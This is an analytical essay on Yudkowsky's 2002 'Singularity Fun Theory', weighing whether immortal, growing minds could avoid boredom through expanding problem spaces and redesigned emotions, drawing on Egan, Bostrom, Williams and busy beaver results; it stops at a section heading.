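# Singularity Fun Theory: Yudkowsky's 2002 argument that posthuman life need not become boring

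## The essay and the worry it answers

In the short essay *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, argues that minds far above the human level could live indefinitely and keep having fun, without running out of new things to do or numbing themselves to boredom. He uses "fun" in more or less its ordinary sense, but builds his case on the fun of solving hard problems unlike any the solver has met before.

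The essay is part of a conversation among transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death. Anyone with that hope is eventually asked what people would do with all the time. In a mailing-list exchange from May 2002, for example, one participant asked what is left to do once a civilization has put all the atoms and energy of its star system to use. Another, Robert Bradbury, suggested exploring the range of possible nanoscale constructions, or inventing new art until it got uninteresting, and then pressing the suspend button until your protons decay. Yudkowsky, in *Re: Post Singularity Earth* (2002), replied "You have fun" and linked to the essay.

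The essay bears the date 25 January 2002. Yudkowsky was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which came into being in July 2000, according to a note he added to *The Plan to Singularity* (1999). He did not think of his subject as remote. Three days earlier a correspondent had tried to pin down his forecast for the Singularity, and Yudkowsky, in *Re: When Singularity?* (2002), gave 2005 to 2020, with 2008 to 2015 more likely. On that schedule his readers would face the boredom problem in person within six to thirteen years. (2015 came and went without a Singularity, which does nothing to the argument itself.)

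The link Yudkowsky gave in May 2002 led to a copy on sysopmind.com. The essay is now on yudkowsky.net, under a note that the Fun Theory Sequence, his blog posts from 2008 and 2009, has made it obsolete. On the site's index page, he calls everything he dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete" but still lists the essay, as *A Theory of Fun*. "Obsolete" is probably too strong, because *Complex Novelty* (2008), one of the later posts, reuses the essay's main thought experiment, about someone who has never seen a Rubik's Cube, almost word for word.

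### The vocabulary

"Singularity" has had several meanings, and Yudkowsky insisted on one of them. His *Re: What is the singularity?* (2001) traces the word to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who compared the future to the centre of a black hole, where physicists' models break down. Vinge had tried to extrapolate technology forward but could not describe a world containing beings more intelligent than himself. In this sense, the Singularity involves both the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the resulting failure of human predictions. Yudkowsky rejected the popular sense, in which the Singularity is just technology changing faster and faster, and in *Re: Hal Finney* (2002) called it a "noncanonical mutant spinoff meme".

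A transhuman is a mind enhanced moderately beyond the human level, and a posthuman is one enhanced radically. The essay mostly uses "transhuman" for both.

An autopotent mind, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, has complete knowledge of itself and complete power to change itself. *Predictions from Philosophy?* considers what would happen if someone tried to motivate such a mind by rewarding it with pleasure for solving a physics problem. The mind would realise that it could switch on the pleasure directly, at full strength and for as long as it liked, and it would drop the physics. Bostrom concludes that no stable autopotent agent could be an egoistic hedonist. It would need a goal outside its own mind, such as solving the problem itself. He also warns against assuming that superintelligences would take up intellectual pursuits merely because they enjoy them, since they could get unlimited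 enjoyment by adjusting their own pleasure centres. Yudkowsky calls this shortcut "blissing out", and he wants a kind of fun that doesn't rely on it.

The essay uses the odd word "sphexishness", which means blind, mechanical repetition. It comes from a story about a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The wasp leaves a paralysed cricket at the mouth of her burrow, checks inside, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the mouth of the burrow and checks inside again. In the usual telling, one wasp did this forty times and never pulled the cricket straight in. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined "sphexish" when he retold the story in a 1982 magazine column, according to World Wide Words, a site on the history of words. The philosopher Daniel Dennett added the noun two years later.

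Real wasps vary more than the anecdote suggests. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced it to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879. But Fabre also described another colony of the same species, where the first wasp he tested repeated the routine two or three times, then seized the cricket by the antennae and dragged it in. Her neighbours learned to do the same, some sooner than others. Around 1900, the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham saw a related wasp give up the routine after four removals, after four again the next day, and after seven on the last day. In a much more systematic study from 1985, Jane Brockmann tried to move the prey fifteen times for each of 31 wasps. Twelve repeated the visit every time, ten broke out of the loop, and the other nine stopped searching or failed to finish for other reasons. The repetition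 may even be useful, since some digger wasps use the trip inside to turn round.

The essay's argument does not depend on whether wasps really behave this way. Yudkowsky needs a word for going through a routine without noticing that it is a routine, but its opposite matters more to him. "Antisphexishness" is the quality that makes people bored with blind repetition. On this account, boredom is how a mind detects such repetition, and the question is what happens to a mind that can detect it and lives forever.

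### Three fears

Yudkowsky opens with a list of worries he had heard from other transhumanists, including that fun might require danger and that self-modification might ruin it. The worries about boredom reduce to three, which have different causes and need different answers.

One form of the worry is about generalizing. People get bored with a task when they see that each new case fits a pattern they already know, and a more intelligent mind sees this sooner. Yudkowsky's example is the step from the ordinary Rubik's Cube to a four-dimensional version, which a human thinks is a whole new problem but a transhuman has in effect already solved. A sufficiently powerful mind might see all problems as basically the same one. A reader commenting on *Complex Novelty* took this to the limit, arguing that if you solve all the problems in one class and then start on other classes, you eventually see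 that every class belongs to the superclass "problems", and the next problem becomes as dull as assembly-line work.

That last step seems hasty. A generalization uses up fun when it solves problems for you, as a method for solving the Cube does for every later Cube. Knowing that two things are both problems doesn't help you solve either. Yudkowsky accepts the milder version of the fear, that transhumans would find human-level challenges boring, but replies that they would have harder ones, and that the supply of these grows with intelligence.

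Another fear is that a mind might become bored by looking inward. Yudkowsky imagines Carol, a person of ordinary intelligence, who has to carry out by hand, on a tape, every elementary computing step of a superintelligence having fun. Carol is bored almost at once because the steps are repetitive, they take up her whole attention, and she cannot see the larger pattern they form. An autopotent mind can inspect its own lowest level, so it might find itself as boring as Carol finds the steps on the tape.

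Yudkowsky replies that watching every computation takes a great many further computations, so a mind would do it sparingly. He adds that a mind that does keep some routine sense of its own machinery can exempt that sense from boredom and leave boredom switched on everywhere else, just as your visual cortex does not get bored with processing images. The fear also depends on a strong reading of "autopotent". Bostrom meant only a good general understanding of one's own architecture, of the sort a superb future neuroscientist might have, which does not require watching individual neurons fire.

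This seems right as an answer to tedium, but the fear may involve more than tedium. Someone might feel deflated on seeing the mechanism behind their own delight, and exempting a sense from boredom would not obviously relieve that feeling. The reply also commits Yudkowsky to editing boredom out of a mind in at least one place, a commitment he needs later. He thinks the edit is acceptable because the machinery beneath the activity repeats, not the activity itself.

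The remaining fear, and the simplest, is that over ten thousand or a million years someone would run out of things worth doing. This requires only that the number of such things be limited and that there be enough time to do them all. Since it doesn't depend on special intelligence or self-inspection, it would apply equally to an ordinary human who never died.

### Peer and the table legs

Yudkowsky illustrates how immortality could go wrong with a novel he loves, Egan's *Permutation City* (1994). One of its characters, Peer, is a Copy, a software version of a scanned human being. He lives in a simulated universe that is supposed to keep growing forever. His exoself, a program that sits outside his mind and adjusts it, supplies him with passions.

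Each of Peer's passions absorbs him completely while it lasts, and the current one is woodwork. He has a warehouse holding 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching two hundred thousand. Before this, he read all the higher mathematics in the library and proved several important new results in group theory. Before that, he wrote more than three hundred comic operas in three languages and staged most of them with puppets. Earlier still, he studied the human brain for sixty-seven years, until he understood consciousness to his own satisfaction.

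In the 2002 essay, Yudkowsky uses Peer's table legs to ask whether a person would have to remove their own sense of repetition, as Peer has, to get through eternity without boredom. In *Complex Novelty*, he calls the passage "utterly horrifying" and also reads it as a claim about how much there is to do. On this reading, after some group theory, some operas and the riddle of consciousness, Peer has exhausted Fun Space, the whole set of activities a mind could find new and engaging, "down to the level of table legs". Yudkowsky also objects to the carving itself. The latest leg teaches Peer nothing that the previous 162,328 did not, and a mind that can make itself enjoy this might as well make itself enjoy tic-tac-toe.

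A reader objected in the comments that Peer has not exhausted anything, because the exoself picks his tasks at random and woodwork happened to come up after some harder ones. A later commenter, who had named himself after Peer, defended the method. He argued that with unlimited time and computing power, hopping at random among everything that could remotely count as fun will eventually cover all of the Fun Space that Peer's mind can reach. He agreed that it would be a poor strategy for anyone with finite time and resources.

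The text supports the objectors on the narrow point of why Peer took up table legs. Egan's exoself imposes new vocations "at random intervals". Strictly speaking, that phrase describes only the timing, but nothing in the passage suggests that Peer had run out of better things to do. The critic Ross Farnell also reads Peer's choices as random. Still, Farnell (2000), in *Attempting Immortality*, finds the fear of running out of things to do elsewhere in the book. On his reading, Peer programs "prosthetic interests" into himself to fill an "abyss of immortality", but this must eventually fail because anyone who lives for ever will "come full circle" and find they have done it all before. So Yudkowsky is about right on the novel's mood, even if he has misread the order of Peer's hobbies.

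His complaint about the carving holds either way. Software makes Peer content with carving, and it would make him equally content with anything else.

### What Yudkowsky sets out to show

People who take the boredom problem seriously have responded in three ways. The philosopher Bernard Williams made famous the view that an endless life must become boring, whatever it contains. David Pearce argues that boredom is a product of the brain, so anyone who can edit the brain can remove it. Yudkowsky argues that the supply of novelty grows with the mind, so a mind can keep its capacity for boredom and seldom feel bored.

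Yudkowsky wants to show that the problem has "at least one humanly understandable solution", and he leaves open whether it is the best one. He does not claim to know that posthuman life will be like this, and could hardly do so given what he means by the Singularity. He repeats the caution that nothing about it is "knowably understandable". Looking for one solution is sensible because Williams's claim that endless life must become boring covers every possible endless life, so a single good counterexample is enough to refute it.

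The fun in the counterexample must be "philosophically acceptable", and each further bit of it must not require exponentially more computing power. Yudkowsky never defines "philosophically acceptable", but the phrase excludes at least blissing out and switching off the sense of repetition entirely. He says at the start that he has no full mathematical analysis.

Yudkowsky is inconsistent about how strong his claim is. Early on he describes his account as sufficient but not necessary, so other kinds of inexhaustible fun may exist. Halfway through he proposes emotional involvement in an ever-expanding space of new problems as "a necessary and sufficient condition". Nothing in the essay supports "necessary", and by the end he returns to the weaker claim, which is the one worth testing. Even the weaker claim assumes that transhumans will keep some part of the human mental architecture indefinitely,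 and he says this assumption leaves the discussion "rather shaky".

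## Whether minds run out of new problems

In July 2001, six months before the essay, Yudkowsky was arguing about this on a mailing list with someone who posted as Zero Powers. Powers expected to run out of new experiences and interesting questions eventually, whether that took a hundred years or a trillion. Powers accepted that there would always be something left to learn, but expected to be bored once 99.9% of the effort produced only a 0.1% advance. This is a better version of the worry than the usual one, because it only requires good problems to become scarce, even if the supply of problems never ends.

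Yudkowsky called this "the pessimistic theory". His optimistic theory was that Fun Space grows exponentially with processing power. If so, a brain with a small multiple of human capacity could think a trillion times faster than we do, for as long as the universe has existed so far, and still have more to explore. A mind that kept growing would never run out, even if it grew only logarithmically, adding the same amount of capacity each time its age doubled.

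Given the premise, these claims are not outlandish. A mind sped up a trillionfold would experience about 4 × 10^29 subjective seconds over the age of the universe. Ninety-nine bits, roughly what a computer uses to store a dozen letters of text, are enough to specify a different problem for each of those seconds. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether Fun Space grows this way. Yudkowsky's evidence that it does was "observed anthropological history".

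### What the essay argues and what it assumes

The 2002 essay makes the case at greater length. Its reply to Carol is that a mind need not be bored by its own machinery, but this doesn't give the mind any new problems to solve.

Yudkowsky uses the Rubik's Cube to illustrate why fun needs novelty. Someone who has never seen anything like it gets most of the fun from working out how to solve it, and much less from solving the next scrambled cube. To have more fun, they have to invent a new game, such as taking a cube that is only a few turns from solved and undoing exactly those turns. Endless fun therefore needs endless novelty, as judged by a mind that can still recognize repetition. Yudkowsky thinks novelty won't run out because each increase in intelligence opens a larger space of problems than it closes.

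There are 2^N strings of N bits, so each extra bit allowed in a problem's description doubles the number of possible descriptions. This doesn't show that minds understand exponentially more problems as they get smarter, or that they enjoy exponentially more. Yudkowsky says he would need a more mathematical theory than he has to show either, and he offers a comparison between apes and humans instead.

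That comparison is weak evidence because it covers a single step, and two points fit a straight line as well as an exponential. It also doesn't separate the effects of brains from those of culture, since people fifty thousand years ago had brains much like ours and no chess, algebra or opera. The comparison does count against the opposite fear, that each small addition to Fun Space would require an enormous increase in intelligence. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the difference in what we can do for fun doesn't look small.

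Yudkowsky is more careful in *Complex Novelty* (2008), where he says that learning "uses up fun", because an insight is valuable exactly when it makes many later problems easier. A first Rubik's Cube teaches a novice about parity, search, and "operators", which are sequences of moves that swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone. Later puzzles teach less, including the four-dimensional Cube, which the 2002 essay used as its example of a whole new problem for a human. Yudkowsky now doubts that it would teach even a human anything as basic as the first Cube did, though he admits he hasn't tried to master it. The two views are compatible, since a puzzle can be new and still shallow, but the later one implies that humans use up novelty faster than the 2002 essay suggested.

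Yudkowsky also counts a problem as fun only if it lies between the trivial and the impossible. As someone learns, some problems become too easy, while hopeless ones become merely very hard, as group theory does for someone who has already solved the Rubik's Cube. Because only problems in this range count, Fun Space must be smaller than the 2^N problems a brain can represent. Yudkowsky suggests that even if it grew only as N squared, there would be "way more fun than you can handle".

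### How fast the supply is used up

Growth in Fun Space doesn't by itself show that a smarter mind would take longer to get bored, because intelligence also raises the speed at which the mind uses up fun problems. A mind that has ten times as many problems and gets through them ten times as fast runs out after the same amount of time. In a mailing-list post of 30 January 2002, five days after the essay, Yudkowsky grants that any finite Fun Space runs out eventually, but he doesn't compare its growth with the speed at which a smarter mind uses it up.

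The comparison could easily weaken Yudkowsky's argument. The Rubik's Cube has about 43 quintillion positions, and one method solves them all. If a single insight routinely solves exponentially many problems, exponential growth in the number of problems may not delay the point at which minds run out of new ones. The delay depends on the number of separate lessons, which is presumably why he was willing to assume growth of only N squared.

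If N is 100, 2^N is about 1.3 × 10^30 and N squared is 10,000. At one problem a day, the larger supply lasts about 3.5 × 10^27 years, but the smaller one lasts just over 27 years, so a person could exhaust it. Yudkowsky doesn't say what N counts, but a brain holds far more than 100 bits. If N is a hundred billion, with one bit for each neuron, N squared is 10^22, and at one problem a day that lasts about two billion times the present age of the universe. For anything the size of a brain, he seems to be right that N squared problems are more than anyone can handle, as long as the mind doesn't also speed up enormously.

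His 2001 claim about logarithmic growth does fail, though, if Fun Space is N squared. Suppose a mind solves problems at a constant rate. If Fun Space is 2^N, the mind can avoid running out of new problems in the long run by adding slightly more than one bit each time its age doubles. If Fun Space is N squared, that growth is too slow, because the square of a logarithm eventually falls behind the number of days lived. The mind would have to double in size each time its age quadrupled. If larger minds also work proportionally faster, its size would have to grow in proportion to its age.

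Such growth is still fairly modest. Yudkowsky's *Continuous Improvement* (2009) assumes that physics permits growth with the cube of time, through expansion at the speed of light. A commenter objected that general relativity limits the number of bits in a sphere to an amount proportional to the square of its radius. Even growth with the square of time would be more than enough, as long as there is more matter to collect.

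Growth at a fixed percentage rate has very different consequences. In the 2001 exchange, Yudkowsky wondered whether a mind might need some minimum rate of improvement to keep a good balance of personal growth, and tried 1% per subjective century. Over a million subjective years, or ten thousand centuries, that rate would multiply a mind's capacity by about 1.6 × 10^43. If capacity scaled with mass as in today's brains, the mind would weigh as much as about ten trillion Suns, or very roughly ten Milky Ways. At a trillionfold speed, it would need all this mass after 32 seconds of outside time.

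Yudkowsky saw the difficulty and said that overcoming it would require something like faster-than-light engineering with negative matter, but that the real problem was getting far enough to face it. His 2009 post has a similar calculation for pleasure, in which improving it by 10% a year uses up room for a 10^47-fold increase in under 1,200 years. So the universe may well be able to supply a mind with new problems for a very long time, even though it can't keep making each century better than the last by a fixed percentage.

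### Busy beavers and the depth of insight

All this arithmetic assumes that there are new lessons to find. In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky considers the possibility that there are only so many insights as deep as parity. Once you had learned them, you would move on to shallower ones, until only facts like 845 times 109 equals 92,105 were left. This is close to what Zero Powers feared. Yudkowsky replies that people can only ever list a bounded set of insights, and that this doesn't show there are no others. For a more positive argument, he turns to the busy beaver function.

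A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, in which a head moves along an endless tape, reading and writing 0s and 1s according to a short table of rules. When every machine with n states, or rows in its table, starts on a tape of all 0s, some halt and the rest run forever. The busy beaver is the machine with the highest score among those that halt. The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the busy beaver game in 1962 with two ways of scoring it, the number of 1s on the tape at the end and the number of steps taken. Yudkowsky's two lists differ because he counted 1s in his January 2002 post and steps in 2008.

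| States | Most marks, as given in 2002 | Most steps, as given in 2008 | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Both exact |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | Both exact |
| 3 | 6 | 21 | Both exact |
| 4 | 13 | 107 | Both exact |
| 5 | At least 4,098 | Believed to be 47,176,870 | Both figures proved exact |
| 6 | At least 1.29 × 10^865 | At least about 2.5 × 10^2879 | Unsolved, with far higher lower bounds |

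No single program can compute the function for every n. If you knew the maximum number of steps for n states, you could run any n-state machine for that long, and if it was still running, you would know it would never stop. That would solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do so. Yudkowsky takes this to suggest an infinite sequence of "learnable deep insights not reducible to any of their predecessors". He calls the argument suggestive but not conclusive, and says that following the sequence would require physics like that in Egan's novels.

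*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine with 748 states that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so it cannot settle the busy beaver value for 748 states. Anyone who wants that value needs a further principle, and no finite number of such principles would settle every busy beaver value.

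This is a theorem, but it doesn't guarantee that the new principles will be deep. One of them could be just the fact that a particular machine never halts, which is no more exciting than the product of 845 and 109.

Fairly few lessons could be learned from the millions of problems in the proof for five states. Blanchard and colleagues had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. Of those that don't simply loop, an improved version of a single technique could decide more than 99.87%. Only thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of these falls into an infinite loop only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps of apparent chaos, and another counts in a number system based on the Fibonacci sequence. Yudkowsky's claim that each new Turing machine seems to show a "new and interesting kind of behavior" can therefore be true at most of rare machines like these.

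The search changed, however, when it reached six-state machines. According to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025), a contributor known as mxdys found a six-state machine in June 2025 that halts only after a number of steps too large to write in the observable universe, even as a tower of powers. Another machine, Antihydra, almost certainly never halts, but proving it seems to require new ideas in pure mathematics. Its behaviour is closely related to the Collatz conjecture, which concerns what happens when you repeatedly halve a number if it's even, or triple it and add one if it's odd. Racheline, who showed the connection, says that "There will always be something new to do" and that the best reason to do mathematics is that it's fun.

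Solvers are also getting faster. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists 608 undecided six-state machines as of 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once, and credits AI with a growing part of the work on the last thousand. *TMBR* (2026), the wiki's monthly research digest, describes AI solvers as a large factor in September's jump in solved machines. Better solvers clear the known problems sooner, and the ones that remain are hard. In 1990, the computer scientist Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state values, which have since been proved.

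### Finite brains and shared insights

If any finite Fun Space runs out, a mind of fixed size can't have endless fun. In *The Immortal's Dilemma*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2015) argues that an immortal mind must either repeat itself or keep expanding. A closed system has only so many distinguishable states, so even a brain with a hundred trillion neurons, each with a hundred trillion possible states, must eventually repeat itself. Since memory is part of the state, it won't know that it is repeating. If you keep expanding instead, your experiences become more and more remote from anything you now recognise, and it becomes doubtful whether the being who has them is you.

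One reader replied that an endless sequence can avoid repetition without passing through every possibility. The decimal 1.010011000111…, for example, never settles into a cycle and never contains a 9. Likewise, someone who lives forever need not turn into Gandhi at some point. That's right, but producing this decimal requires keeping count of ever-longer runs of digits, which a machine with finitely many states can't do, so the example already assumes a mind that grows.

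Yudkowsky is committed to growth, and had a reason for it other than novelty. In the same days of July 2001, he told Powers that human mental software did not evolve to accumulate a thousand years of experience, so anyone who lives long enough will have to change cognitive architecture. Powers doubted this, since nobody has reached even two hundred and old brains seem to fail from wear. If Yudkowsky is right, anyone who lives very long will drift away from their present self, whether or not they look for novelty. Gradual change also gives the mind at each stage a reason to care about the next, but it doesn't obviously give you a reason today to care about the mind that eventually results.

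A reader of *Complex Novelty* said that if Fun Space ran out, he would remove some of his memories and start again in a simulated twenty-first century. This would make any Fun Space last forever, but it looks a lot like what Peer's exoself does to make table legs satisfying, except that it removes the evidence of repetition instead of the boredom. Schwitzgebel mentions an acquaintance whose mother had severe amnesia and kept begging to go to Las Vegas. He took her, and on the day they got back she begged to go again, saying she never got to go there anymore.

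Another of Schwitzgebel's readers doubted that expansion helps. Someone who had seen every possible image at one resolution would find nothing meaningfully new at a higher one, only enlargements and patchworks of those images. He suspected that experience in general is like this, just as a computer that is already universal gains no new powers from a fancier design. Yudkowsky attributes to Egan the related view that humans can already understand anything understandable. The point about images seems right. But a universal computer can compute anything computable only if it has enough memory, and knowing all the parts of something doesn't mean knowing the whole, just as knowing the alphabet doesn't mean knowing every book in English.

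One commenter on *Complex Novelty* expected that minds would one day copy insights directly from each other. An insight would then be fun only if it was new to everyone, and working out a known one the slow way would be a pretence. Ten billion minds that shared everything would use up Fun Space ten billion times as fast. If Fun Space grows as 2^N, as in the 2001 theory, 34 more bits make up for this, and the objection is harmless. The objection is serious if Fun Space grows as N squared, as in the cautious 2008 version, because each mind would have to be a hundred thousand times larger.

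People don't always need to be the first to solve a problem, though. Another commenter called working out the Cube the highlight of seventh grade and was proud of not having used a "cheater book", so the book's existence hadn't spoiled the puzzle. But this satisfaction depends on ignoring the available solutions, which might be hard in a society where everyone else copies them.

### An attempt at a definition

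Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, tried to formalize the question. They define a function, fun(x, y), that is either true or false for a given mind x and string of information y. It is true if the mind can turn the string into knowledge and either has never done so before ("novelty fun") or enjoys working it out ("process fun"). A biologist who finds a new beetle by her usual methods has novelty fun. Euler, who knew Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes and found a different one, may have had process fun. Washing the dishes provides neither kind of fun. Fun Space is infinite if the function is true for infinitely many pairs, which they say they cannot prove.

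Taken literally, Ziesche and Yampolskiy's definition makes the question too easy to answer, because it counts any new string that a mind can make sense of as fun. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave a degenerate example that would qualify, in which a mind with unlimited memory spends a year contemplating the number 1, then a year on 2, and so on. Ziesche and Yampolskiy clearly don't mean this, since they also point out that plenty of novelties are boring. Their function also leaves out time, although a string stops being new once the mind has used it, so the function can't express how fast a mind uses up its supply. They do argue that technology has increased access to Fun Space through history, which is another reason not to attribute the whole difference between apes and humans to brains.

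The definition doesn't explain why some new things are worth the trouble. One commenter on *Complex Novelty* couldn't see how solving the nth irrelevant mathematical problem was any better than turning the nth table leg. Yudkowsky can answer that the theorem teaches you something and the leg doesn't, but you also learn something by multiplying 845 by 109. Another commenter asked what a perfect world would look like for a professional golfer who hates mathematics. A game designer replied that fun in games is mostly learning, so mathematics can stand in for any complex system a person might learn. That may be true of the golfer's fun, but it doesn't make the golfer want to prove theorems. An endless supply of problems is only useful to a mind that cares about solving them, so the essay goes on to propose redesigning the emotions as well.

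## Whether redesigned emotions would keep life worth living

Yudkowsky doubts that purely abstract problems could keep anyone motivated for a million years. People care about what they do because they have drives such as hunger, lust and love, which reward what helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Solving four-dimensional puzzles didn't help them do either, so no such drive rewards it. He first considers whether an existing drive could supply endless fun, using food as his example.

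### Why food isn't enough

Lettuce is now the healthier choice, but fat still tastes better because it did far more to keep people alive fifty thousand years ago. Tastes also combine with smells and textures, so there are vastly more possible meals than built-in likes and dislikes. Yudkowsky calls this set of possible meals Food Space and says it will still run out eventually.

With a thousand ingredients and ten in each dish, a cook could make about 2.6 × 10^23 different dishes. Trying them all at three a day would take about 17 billion times the present age of the universe, but long before then, every new dish would taste much like an old one. Similarly, the Rubik's Cube has far more positions than it offers different experiences.

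His other complaint is that eating no longer achieves anything. Our ancestors had to hunt or gather their meals. The nearest modern equivalent is working extra hard to pay for a fancy dinner, which he suspects people only do for a date. He also suggests why people haven't already tired of food. Eating mostly escapes conscious attention, and because our ancestors had to do it endlessly, we have an unusually weak sense of repetition about it. If so, evolution already keeps people interested in food in a milder version of the way Peer's software keeps him interested in table legs, and few people object to it.

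Yudkowsky ranks remedies for people who worry that they will miss eating after uploading, or moving their minds into computers. They could eat a million bags of virtual potato chips without gaining weight, which he calls "very philosophically unenlightened". He considers it only slightly better to try every good meal until Food Space runs out. A bolder transhumanist might connect the food drive to an entirely new sense in a virtual world, but if that sense is no more complex than taste, it will get boring just as fast. He ranks switching on the sensation of good taste with nothing to taste, or stimulating the pleasure centre directly, as worst.

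For Yudkowsky, pleasure has to come from doing something, and the activity has to be complex enough to last. He therefore rejects attaching the pleasures of sex to the Rubik's Cube, which is probably less complex than sex and is a one-player game.

### Emotional involvement

Yudkowsky proposes keeping human drives but attaching them to the ever-expanding space of new problems. The drives should produce "emotional involvement" by rewarding progress on subtasks at every level as well as the final goal. Hunger already works this way, rewarding tasting, chewing and swallowing rather than just delivering one burst of pleasure in proportion to the calories. A redesigned drive could make tension and anticipation rise as the solver approaches each subgoal, wherever the remaining distance can be measured well. Social emotions could similarly attach to ever more complex games with many players.

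Yudkowsky adds two restrictions. Solving subproblems from a small, fixed set must never bring rewards, and the pleasure of subtasks should always accompany the joy of discovering something new at the highest level.

The Rubik's Cube shows why the first restriction matters. A cube has only eighteen possible moves, three for each of its six faces. A mind that enjoyed every turn for its own sake could twist it forever, much as Peer carves, but a mind that enjoyed finding unfamiliar sequences, such as a way to move only three corners, would lose interest once they became familiar. The rewards therefore have to stop at the level where steps begin to repeat, and this level rises as the mind learns. Yudkowsky doesn't say how a drive would keep track of that level.

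The food example shows that one ordinary pleasure falls short, but Yudkowsky doesn't show that others, such as music and friendship, do too. The example therefore doesn't support his stronger claim that inexhaustible fun requires this kind of involvement.

### Altruism in a safe world

Love and altruism are harder to redesign, because some of our emotions are suited to a hostile universe. If humanity makes the world safe, you may never be able to save a loved one's life, because nobody you love will be in danger. Yudkowsky points out that plenty of people never save their spouse's life and don't feel emotionally impoverished. He worries more that people might never be able to do anything for each other that they couldn't do for themselves.

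Altruism towards a loved one requires that they badly want something they can't get alone. Yudkowsky's example is helping them conquer a kingdom in EverQuest, an online fantasy game. This would count as serious help only if failure would make the loved one unhappy. So either transhumans keep a few unfulfilled desires and a limited amount of unhappiness, or someone adjusts their feelings so that giving a large benefit is as satisfying as preventing a disaster. Yudkowsky also suggests a refinement in which the loved one is unhappy about lacking the kingdom only if their exoself predicts that they will eventually get it, perhaps after a very long time.

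Yudkowsky isn't sure that this "managed unhappiness" is a good idea. Some important emotions depend on people sometimes being unhappy, but that may not be a good enough reason to bring unhappiness into a world that could do without it. The unhappiness might also feel fake to someone who could switch it off. His answer is to remove either the feeling that unhappiness is real only if it's unavoidable or the temptation to switch it off.

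The alternative is a simulated rescue, such as playing Scully in an episode of *The X-Files* and saving Mulder, a puppet run by an AI. If you erased your memory of the outside world to make the simulation convincing, it would be unclear whether the frightened person inside it had consented. You could instead keep your memories and rewire your emotions, so that you were desperate to save Mulder even though you knew he was a puppet. Yudkowsky thinks this "may well cross the line between emotional reengineering and self-delusion", and prefers the multiplayer game.

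There seems to be a principle here, although Yudkowsky doesn't state it. The problem with the rewired Scully is that there is nobody for her to save, not that she is deluded in the usual sense, since she has no false beliefs. In EverQuest, a real person wants the kingdom and can't get it alone. The principle could be that you may change how strongly you feel, but the object of the feeling must have whatever the feeling is about. This would also explain what is wrong with Peer, who knows all the facts about his table legs but gets far more satisfaction from them than they deserve.

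However, the rule allows strange cases, such as a designer giving your partner a desire for a kingdom just so that you can be generous. Her desire and your help are real, but the situation is about as staged as the puppet show. The rule may also be too strict about fiction. Pearce (1995), in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, observes that people watching a play or reading a thriller don't usually mind that the characters are fictional. Strong feelings about people we know to be unreal are normal, so Scully's case may differ from watching a film mainly in degree.

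Yudkowsky would accept some emotions becoming rare or disappearing. He wouldn't be disturbed if altruism became rare, as long as everyone had at least one chance at it, and he thinks life loses no meaning if you are "never, ever afraid of snakes".

Yudkowsky concedes the more general weakness that a drive to solve puzzles instead of eating is still arbitrary when viewed from far enough away. He replies that our present taste for fat is also arbitrary, and repetitive too, since people "have even been known to eat more than one Pringle". This is a fair defence of the new drives as an improvement. But nobody chose to like fat, whereas someone who redesigns their emotions has to choose among possible drives and needs a reason their present self can accept.

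### Williams's dilemma

The need for such a reason is central to Bernard Williams's case against immortality in "The Makropulos Case" (1973). His example is Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a play by Karel Čapek that Leoš Janáček made into an opera. Her father, physician to a sixteenth-century emperor, tested an elixir of life on her. By Williams's count she is 342 and has been 42 for three hundred years. She has become bored, cold and indifferent to everything, and she refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

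Williams distinguishes two kinds of desire. A conditional desire, such as wanting to eat when you are hungry, assumes that you will be alive. A categorical desire, such as wanting to bring up your child, gives you a reason to be alive. Elina has no categorical desires left, because everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character has already happened.

If your character stays fixed, you will eventually use up everything that can matter to someone like you. If it changes enough to avoid this, you may have no reason to want the life that follows, even if the person living it is still you, because Williams requires that a future hold out some hope for the desires you have now.

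Critics often object that people keep acquiring new interests, so nobody has to live forever on the same ones. Gorman (2016), in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, gives Williams a better argument. There may be infinitely many things to do, but at any point a person can take a real interest only in some of them, depending on who they are and what they have already done. Adopting an interest because you need one doesn't solve this problem. On the way to London, you take an "interest" in finding your seat on the plane only because you want to get there. Similarly, Gorman argues, if you took up pottery purely to make eternity bearable, it would give you no independent reason to go on living, and the project would feel alien to you.

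The essay's redesign avoids the first half of the dilemma by having minds grow and move on to new problems, but it faces the second half, since people would adopt new emotions because the old ones can't last. Yudkowsky can answer that a person who chose a love of puzzles for the sake of eternity would afterwards love puzzles for their own sake, so the interest would no longer depend on the reason for choosing it. That seems right about the person after the change, but the person deciding beforehand may see only a stranger who enjoys puzzles.

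In a passage that Gorman quotes, Williams allows that someone might regain an interest in a distant future after seeing the "series of changes leading from here to there". A mind that enlarged its curiosity a little at a time could perhaps go through such a series, but attaching hunger to an unfamiliar class of problems seems more like an abrupt change.

### Pleasures that don't wear out

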